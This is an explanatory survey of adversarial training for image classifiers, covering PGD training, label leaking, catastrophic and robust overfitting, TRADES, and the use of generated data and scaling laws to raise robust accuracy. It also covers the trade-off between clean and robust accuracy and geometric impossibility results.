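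In a simple example, a model has one weight θ, the perturbation δ can be anything between −10 and 10, and the loss is θδ − δ²/2. For θ = 3, the worst perturbation is δ = 3, with a loss of 4.5. If the weight drops to 2.9 and δ stays at 3, the loss falls to 4.2. Switching to the new worst perturbation, δ = 2.9, raises the loss by only 0.005, to 4.205, because the loss as a function of δ is nearly flat around its maximum.

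Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Rectified linear units put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues point out that training almost never lands exactly on one. More seriously, PGD finds only local maxima. In the example, the correct slope is 3. An attack that stopped at δ = 1 would give a slope of 1, which is too small but has the right sign. An attack that stopped at δ = −1 would give a slope of −1, and the weight update would then increase the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller set of perturbations, so the update still makes progress against that set. This is correct, but it gives no protection against perturbations outside that set.

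They also state that when several perturbations tie for the worst, the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This is not true in general. If the worst-case loss is the larger of θ and −θ, the two tie at θ = 0, and any step that lowers one raises the other, so the worst-case loss rises. A better argument for the method is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

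### Results and the role of network size

On MNIST, with pixel changes limited to 0.3, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the single-step fast gradient sign method. The adversarially trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried.

Mądry and colleagues inspected this network to see how it withstood the attacks. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter copies the image and sets every pixel below a threshold to zero, which erases small changes to dark pixels. They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

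"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) compares three ways of training a classifier on CIFAR-10: on unaltered images, on single-step adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples made with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). It applies each method to a standard residual network and to a version with layers ten times as wide. The adversarial examples could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range.

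| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under single-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | Single-step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Single-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

*RobustBench* now lists the wide PGD-trained model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.04%. This drop of less than two percentage points is small compared with the collapse of most other defences from that period.

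Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classification needs a larger network because the boundary between classes has to go around a whole box of allowed images for each photograph, rather than a single point. Their smallest MNIST network, which had two filters in its first layer, could learn to read digits with ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1.

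### Label leaking

In the table, the networks trained on single-step examples classify attacked images better than unaltered ones, though an effective attack should lower accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found the same effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that the fast gradient sign method had altered by 8/255.

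Because the method uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable perturbation, a network can learn to identify the label from the perturbation itself. Kurakin and colleagues prevented this by computing a step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which does not require the correct label. Accuracy was then 73.4% with pixel changes of up to 8/255, compared with 77.3% on unaltered images.

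However, removing the label leak did not make the network robust. An iterative attack towards the least likely class reduced its accuracy to 3.0% at 8/255, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even for examples made without true labels. In the networks it studied, a small step in the direction meant to raise the loss could lower it.

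### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training is appealing because it needs only two forward and backward passes per image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that single-step training can work if the attack starts at a random point within the budget. They tested the CIFAR-10 models below with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, within a budget of 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
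|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues' best model from single-step training with a random start was 4.6 points behind the PGD model trained with the same speed-ups, but it took less than a fifth of the time to train. They still describe the method as being as effective as PGD training. Single-step training does give real robustness, as they showed on small MNIST networks where they could compute the worst case exactly. At a limit of 0.1, it gave 96.8% accuracy and PGD training gave 96.7%.

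The models with 0% robust accuracy had first become moderately robust during training, then lost all their robustness within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

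A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the input gradient is about the same throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients pointed in similar directions until the collapse, when the similarity dropped sharply. After that, the single step no longer produced images that fooled the network, so the network was training on easy examples.

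Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied, since without it a single step moves every pixel value by the full limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every value in PGD examples to one end of its allowed range. Training on these examples gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for unmodified PGD, so variety is not essential.

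"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. With a limit of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a pixel whose random offset is −8/255 ends at only 2/255, whereas one that starts at 5/255 stops at the limit. On average, the perturbation is about as long as if every pixel value had moved by 7/255, and the gradient changes less over this shorter distance. Training with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with the random start.

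If this explanation is right, the random start should also fail at larger budgets, and it does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest usable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start also failed in longer training, where it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

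Wong and colleagues check a small batch with five-step PGD after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins, which restored robustness even without random starts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the loss gradients at the image and at a random nearby point. It prevented the collapse at the larger budgets they tested and came close to ten-step PGD training. Zhao and colleagues' survey describes another approach, which starts each attack from the perturbation found for the same image in the previous epoch. Over several epochs, the single steps build up into something like a multi-step attack.

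### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective asks for the correct label on the altered image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split this demand into two parts. An image counts towards robust error if the classifier gets the original wrong, or if it gets the original right but some allowed perturbation changes the answer. They call the share of images in the latter group the boundary error. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

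L(f(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

- L(f(x), y) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. It rewards clean accuracy.
- KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) measures how far the confidences f(x′) on an altered image differ from the confidences f(x) on the original. It rewards consistent answers within the budget, whether or not they are correct.
- β sets the weight of consistency relative to clean accuracy.

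Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ and allow other measures of difference. The measure shown here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i) for confidences p and q, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also uses. In the frog example, the confidences were 84%, 11% and 4% on the original and 11%, 79% and 11% after the attack. The divergence is 1.49 and the ordinary loss is 0.17, so the total is 1.66 with β = 1 and 9.1 with β = 6.

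The TRADES attack raises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy loss. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so PGD would have no direction to move in if it started there. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from a copy of the image with a little random noise added. The consistency term doesn't depend on labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

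Raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. Most of the gain in robustness came before β reached 1. A larger network with β = 6 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy. Its 43.4% robust error consisted of 15.1 points of ordinary error and 28.3 points of boundary error. Mądry and colleagues' model had 47.0% robust accuracy under the same 20-step attack, so TRADES appeared to be a large improvement.

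### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that most of this improvement came from the choice of when to stop training. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely lowers test accuracy. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall after a certain point, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps improving. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the program first reduced the size of its weight updates, at epoch 100. Rice and colleagues call the decline robust overfitting.

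| Dataset | L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting happens gradually in PGD training, unlike catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse of single-step training. Early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best point in training, avoids most of the drop in robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES with the same architecture and 20-step attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

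Using test images to choose when to stop training gives an unfair advantage, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this choice. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 53.3% from choosing on the test set.

They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, erasing patches of images and blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these did better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness still declined. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, combined with early stopping, gave a clear improvement, to 59.8%.

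Another response is weight averaging, in which the program keeps a second set of weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights after each update. With a typical setting of 0.9999, the new average is 0.9999 times the old average plus 0.0001 times the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 10,000 or so updates. Averaging smooths out fluctuations between updates, and researchers have used it in improved training recipes for CIFAR-10. But Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that it had little or no effect on robustness.

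Rice and colleagues' result suggests that an apparent gain from any new training method may instead come from the stopping point or another setting. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in testing whether AI agents can invent machine learning methods. Its 140 tasks, which include robust training, fix shared settings such as the number of epochs and require existing methods to reproduce their published results. Across all the tasks, agents based on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were better at tuning than at inventing methods and did not reliably match human designs, though more capable models have since appeared.

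### Choosing the training budget

The training objective only penalises errors on perturbations within the allowed set. If the test limit is larger than the training limit, the classifier may resist every perturbation it trained on and fail on slightly larger ones. Mądry and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test limit passed the training limit of 0.3. The thresholds in the first layer probably explain the drop, because a threshold just above 0.3 removes a change of 0.3 to a black pixel but not a change of 0.35.

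PGD training at the test budget also covers every smaller budget, because the allowed set includes the smaller perturbations. Single-step training does not ensure this. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so they drew a random budget between 0 and 16 brightness steps for each image.

Training with a larger limit on pixel changes makes the task harder and lowers accuracy on clean images. When Wong and colleagues doubled the limit on ImageNet from 2/255 to 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.5%. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-trained models had 50.5% robust accuracy when trained and tested at 8/255, but 30.7% at 16/255.

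If the budget is large enough for an attacker to turn an image into one of another class, the objective becomes contradictory. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error, but an attacker with a budget of ε can always push the input into a neighbouring interval, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures. Adversarial training at this budget would therefore favour the useless constant classifier.

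### Protection against other norms

A model trained under one norm is partly protected under another, because the two sets of allowed perturbations overlap but, at the usual budgets, each also contains perturbations that the other excludes.

To measure how well protection against one type of perturbation carries over to others, Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet models only against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, then tested them with AutoAttack under L∞, L2 and L1 limits. The full recipe in the table starts from a well-trained standard model, uses heavily distorted training images and runs for 300 epochs instead of 50.

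| Version of ConvNeXt-T | Clean accuracy | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, basic training | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| Convolutional stem, basic training | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Original, full recipe | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| Convolutional stem, full recipe | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The network's first layer cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches. Replacing it with a convolutional stem, which consists of two layers of overlapping filters, barely changed robustness to L∞ perturbations but added about ten points under the other two norms. Two models with almost the same L∞ score can therefore differ greatly in their robustness to other attacks.

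Weak attacks can also make protection appear to carry over from one distance measure to another when it doesn't. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, trained under L∞, still looked quite accurate at an L2 budget of 4.5, but a later attack by Brendel and colleagues typically needed about a quarter of that distance to fool it. The model's first-layer thresholds have zero slope for dark pixels, which probably kept PGD from finding successful perturbations.

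To defend against perturbations measured by different norms, a classifier can be trained against several norms at once. The allowed set is then the union of the sets for each norm, for example every perturbation within the L∞, L2 or L1 budget. In the simplest version, the program runs one attack per norm on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, or on the average of the losses. With three norms, the attacks take roughly three times as much computation as with one.

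Singh and colleagues note that training for several norms at once gives less robustness under each norm than training for that norm alone. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models under L2, one trained for three norms and the other for L∞. The model trained for three norms was more robust only at budgets above the standard 0.5.

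## How much robustness adversarial training gives and what it costs

The classifier that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 gets 44% of CIFAR-10 test images right under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. The best classifiers now reach almost 75%. They still rely on adversarial training, but with larger networks, longer training and far more images.

### Why robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to explain why robustness requires more images. Each input is a list of d numbers. In the first class, the average at each position is either +1 or −1, and the second class has all the signs reversed. Each input equals its class's averages plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A learner can flip the signs of the examples from the second class, average all the examples, and use the result as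 the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose there are 10,000 numbers, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.5. Accuracy then depends on the number of training examples:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | almost 0% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 57% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the classifier learns from a single example, each weight is ±1 plus an error of about 5. On an unaltered input, these errors mostly cancel over the 10,000 positions, and the score averages 10,000 in favour of the correct class. An attacker shifts each input number in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, so the errors add up and the score falls by about 20,300, which reverses the answer. After 20 examples, the typical error in a weight is 1.1, and the attack lowers the score by only 6,100, which is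 too little to reverse an average score.

Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple model of data with d dimensions. If the noise grows as the fourth root of d, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d. They proved that no learning method can do much better. Photographs do not follow this model, but robust overfitting suggests that networks trained on only 50,000 photographs also have too little data.

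### Unlabelled and generated images

In the model above, a classifier trained on one labelled example is right 99.996% of the time, so it can label the next nineteen examples itself. Carmon and colleagues applied this idea to photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 more photographs from the web, and then ran adversarial training on both sets.

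In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with images generated by a diffusion model. This is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports further gains from a newer diffusion model. RobustBench lists these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

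| Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Rice and colleagues, 2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 photographs (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 20 million generated (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

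These gains are surprising because the diffusion models learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so they cannot add information about frogs or trucks that those images lack. The generated images probably help by adding variety. A classifier that sees the same photographs hundreds of times fits their particular perturbations, and new images make that harder.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images in training and tested each network with 40 steps of PGD:

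| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training without any real photographs lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. The clean accuracy in the first row is low partly because the network is a vision transformer, which needs more data than a WideResNet even in ordinary training.

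### The best results on CIFAR-10

In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The model is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

The highest published robust accuracy appears to be 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 for a model with 95.76% clean accuracy. The leaderboard does not include this model, a large vision transformer (ViT-L/2) that cuts each image into patches of 2×2 pixels and compares every patch with every other. Wu and colleagues trained it with TRADES on a mixture of real images and 50 million generated ones.

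Much of the improvement came from longer training, which raised the same network's robust accuracy from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues tested the final weights instead of choosing the best checkpoint from training. Training for that long on only the original photographs would probably have caused severe robust overfitting.

On CIFAR-100, the same approach gave 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy. The top model on RobustBench has 42.66% and 75.22%.

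### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much this approach could improve with more computation. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With few exceptions, they used each image only once per network. They varied image quality by using seven generator settings, and measured it by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero when those statistics match.

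They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

L = A/N^p + B′/D^q + E′

- N is the number of weights. The first term shrinks as the network grows.
- D is the number of training images. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows.
- E′ is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become.

The formula accounts for image quality through B′ = B(1 + FID)^r and E′ = E(1 + FID)^s, so poorer images make extra data less useful and raise the minimum loss. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs with the best generator, and r and s to runs with three other generators. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

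Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss formula gives the lowest loss when N and D grow at nearly the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times larger and train on about eleven times as many images.

The 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy was too large for its dataset by this standard. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%. Their model with 73.71% robust accuracy took more than 10²¹ operations.

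The fitted minimum loss is 0.56 with an image generator that has an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 with a perfect generator. A loss of 0.48 implies that accuracy would level off near 90%. People in a small study by the same team had a similar average score, and some of their errors occurred because the attack had changed what the images appeared to show. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors used to train large language models.

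Both estimates extrapolate a long way, since 10³⁰ operations is up to a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% model. A second formula gave a minimum loss of 0.52 for a perfect generator, instead of 0.48. The estimates also cover only one recipe, WideResNets trained with TRADES, and another kind of network or a better training method could follow a different curve. There is good evidence that scaling up this recipe gives slowly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that every recipe will stop near 90%.

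### Learning from a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model can also help without producing more images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use its internal signals as a second training target. For each training image, their method works as follows:

1. Run an attack on the classifier to get an altered image.
2. Add a little noise to the original image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and record the signals in a middle layer.
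3. Pass the altered image through the classifier, and use a small extra network to convert its internal signals to the same format.
4. Update the classifier to lower the usual adversarial loss and to make the two sets of signals more similar.

The total loss is the adversarial loss minus λ times the cosine similarity of the two sets, with λ = 1.2. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it classifies images as fast as before.

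| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.5% → 70.0% | 36.5% → 37.4% |
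| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

The gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is smaller when training already includes millions of generated images. With 1 million of them, the method raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1% in 400 epochs, but training for 800 epochs without it gave 64.0%. The method's advantage over longer training was larger in clean accuracy, at 92.3% compared with 91.4%.

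To test whether any network trained on noisy images would give the same benefit, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, which is lower than without a second target, so the benefit seems to depend on learning to remove noise.

### ImageNet and training on web images

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at the usual limit of 4/255, and 83.9% clean accuracy. The best earlier model in their comparison had 59.6% and 78.9%. Their network has about a billion weights, and they trained it on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

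Web images have captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues used CLIP's frozen text encoder to turn each caption into a vector. The network learned to produce a matching vector for each image, while the attack changed the image to make the two vectors match less closely.

Training on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about twenty times as much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network first on 5.12 billion images reduced to 84×84 pixels, with two-step attacks, and then on 38.4 million images at 224×224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336×336, with three-step attacks. In total, this took about twelve times as much computation as the earlier 59.6% model.

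In smaller experiments, Wang and colleagues separated the effects of data and network size. Adding ImageNet-21K, a set of 13 million images, while keeping the number of training steps the same raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%. Enlarging the network while training on ImageNet alone raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Larger networks seem to need more varied images before they become more robust.

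The billion-weight model was trained only against L∞ perturbations, but its robust accuracy was 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an L1 budget of 75. The best earlier L∞-trained models in the comparison reached 56.2% and 33.8%, respectively. The gains from training at this scale therefore extended to types of perturbation the model was not trained against.

### Whether ordinary training on more images is enough

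Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would help if training on very large ordinary datasets made models robust without it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often altered images fooled a model that had classified the originals correctly. The alterations included random changes, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects.

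The average success rate of these attacks fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images, following 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images), in per cent. The predicted rate is 36% for the smallest training set and still 23% for the largest. The success rate also fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in weights, though models with more weights tended to have more training data too.

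Curating the training images also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on a carefully selected set of images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

These results cannot be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255 or 4/255, because Zimmerli and colleagues set no norm limit and none of their attacks used the model's gradients. A model can correctly classify images with blur or overlaid patterns but still fail when an attacker computes a change of a few brightness steps. Small targeted changes still fool CLIP, for example, despite its huge training set. Ordinary training on more data helps with many visible distortions, but there is little evidence that it can replace adversarial training against small computed changes.

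### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving a standard model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from *RobustBench*. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first to the best standard model on each dataset and then to a standard model with the same or a similar architecture.

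| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best standard models often use newer architectures. It is still approximate, since for about half of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average gap on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the gap on CIFAR-10 under L∞ rises slightly to 7.9. The models were also trained with different recipes, and some robust models had millions more images than their standard counterparts. The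 gap might be larger if both were trained on equal data.

The average includes many old models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 under L∞ have clean accuracy that is on average 5.9 points below the best standard model's 99.5%. Even Wu and colleagues' transformer, which Bunzel did not include, has 95.76% clean accuracy, so it makes more than eight times as many errors on unaltered images as the best standard model.

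Combining a standard network with a robust one can recover some of the accuracy lost on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, one such ensemble on RobustBench, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A robust WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on its own. The ensemble is therefore about two points more accurate on unaltered images and about one point less accurate under attack.

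### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some problems force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. In their example, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. A single strong feature equals the label with some fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise equals its opposite. Many weak features, say 10,000, each equal 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

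A single weak feature is correct only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, and the sign of the average is correct 99.87% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under the attack.

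No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Without an attack, 5% of the inputs labelled +1 have a strong feature of −1 and weak features that lean towards +1. Under the attack, 95% of the inputs labelled −1 have this same pattern, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. A classifier that labels these inputs +1 is right for the first group but wrong for the second, which is 19 times as large. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate, or 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

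More data or a larger network would not change this result, but a smaller budget would. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.003, the averaging classifier still has 99.7% robust accuracy. The conflict arises because the larger budget lets an attacker make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Whether photographs present the same conflict at 8/255 depends on whether they have useful features that changes this small can reverse.

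### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues reported in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the classes in common image datasets are well separated. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, or 54 brightness steps. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 steps cannot turn one of these images into the other, or even move both to the same image halfway between.

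A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these images. It could give each input the label of the nearest training image. After a change of 8 steps, the original image would still be at most 8 steps away, and every training image from another class would be at least 46 steps away. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the data itself.

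The measurement rules out the simplest form of conflict, in which known photographs from two classes lie within the attacker's budget of each other, but not the kind that Tsipras and colleagues described. Their example has thousands of noisy features, so any two inputs are likely to differ a lot in at least one of them. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from it, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the budget. The sample would pass the separation test easily, although the trade-off is certain. Robustness is also easier to achieve on known images than on new ones, and copying the label of the nearest known photograph classifies new photographs poorly.

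Experiments with more data are better evidence that part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, raising β, the weight on consistent predictions in TRADES, increased robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 50 million generated images, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

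Since 2019, training on more data has raised accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. This fits the view that much of the measured loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training comes from having too few training images. A gap remains at the largest scales tried so far, and nobody has shown whether more data would close it.

### Impossibility results from geometry

There are other arguments that small perturbations will defeat any classifier, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most of a region lies close to its boundary. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a version of this for every possible classifier. Their proof applies to any class that contains no more than half of all possible images, so it covers all classes except perhaps one.

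In this argument, two images are neighbours if they differ in a single pixel value. Any set of images that is not too large has many neighbours outside it, and each further step reaches many more. If a large part of a class were many steps from the boundary, all the images within those steps would also belong to the class, and there would be more of them than the class can hold.

For colour images of n×n pixels, fewer than a fraction r of the images in such a class can withstand every change to

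2 + n·√(1.5 · ln(2/r))

values. On images of CIFAR-10's size, with r = 1%, this comes to 92 of the 3,072 values. An attacker can thus change the answer for more than 99% of the images in the class by altering 3% of the values. Dai and Gifford also show that the bound cannot be much lower. A classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness is above or below the midpoint comes within a constant factor of it.

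The usual perturbation budgets are smaller than the changes in this theorem. For L2, the same calculation gives a distance of about 3.7, more than seven times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The theorem's bound is not useful for L∞, because it allows every pixel value to move across the whole range from black to white.

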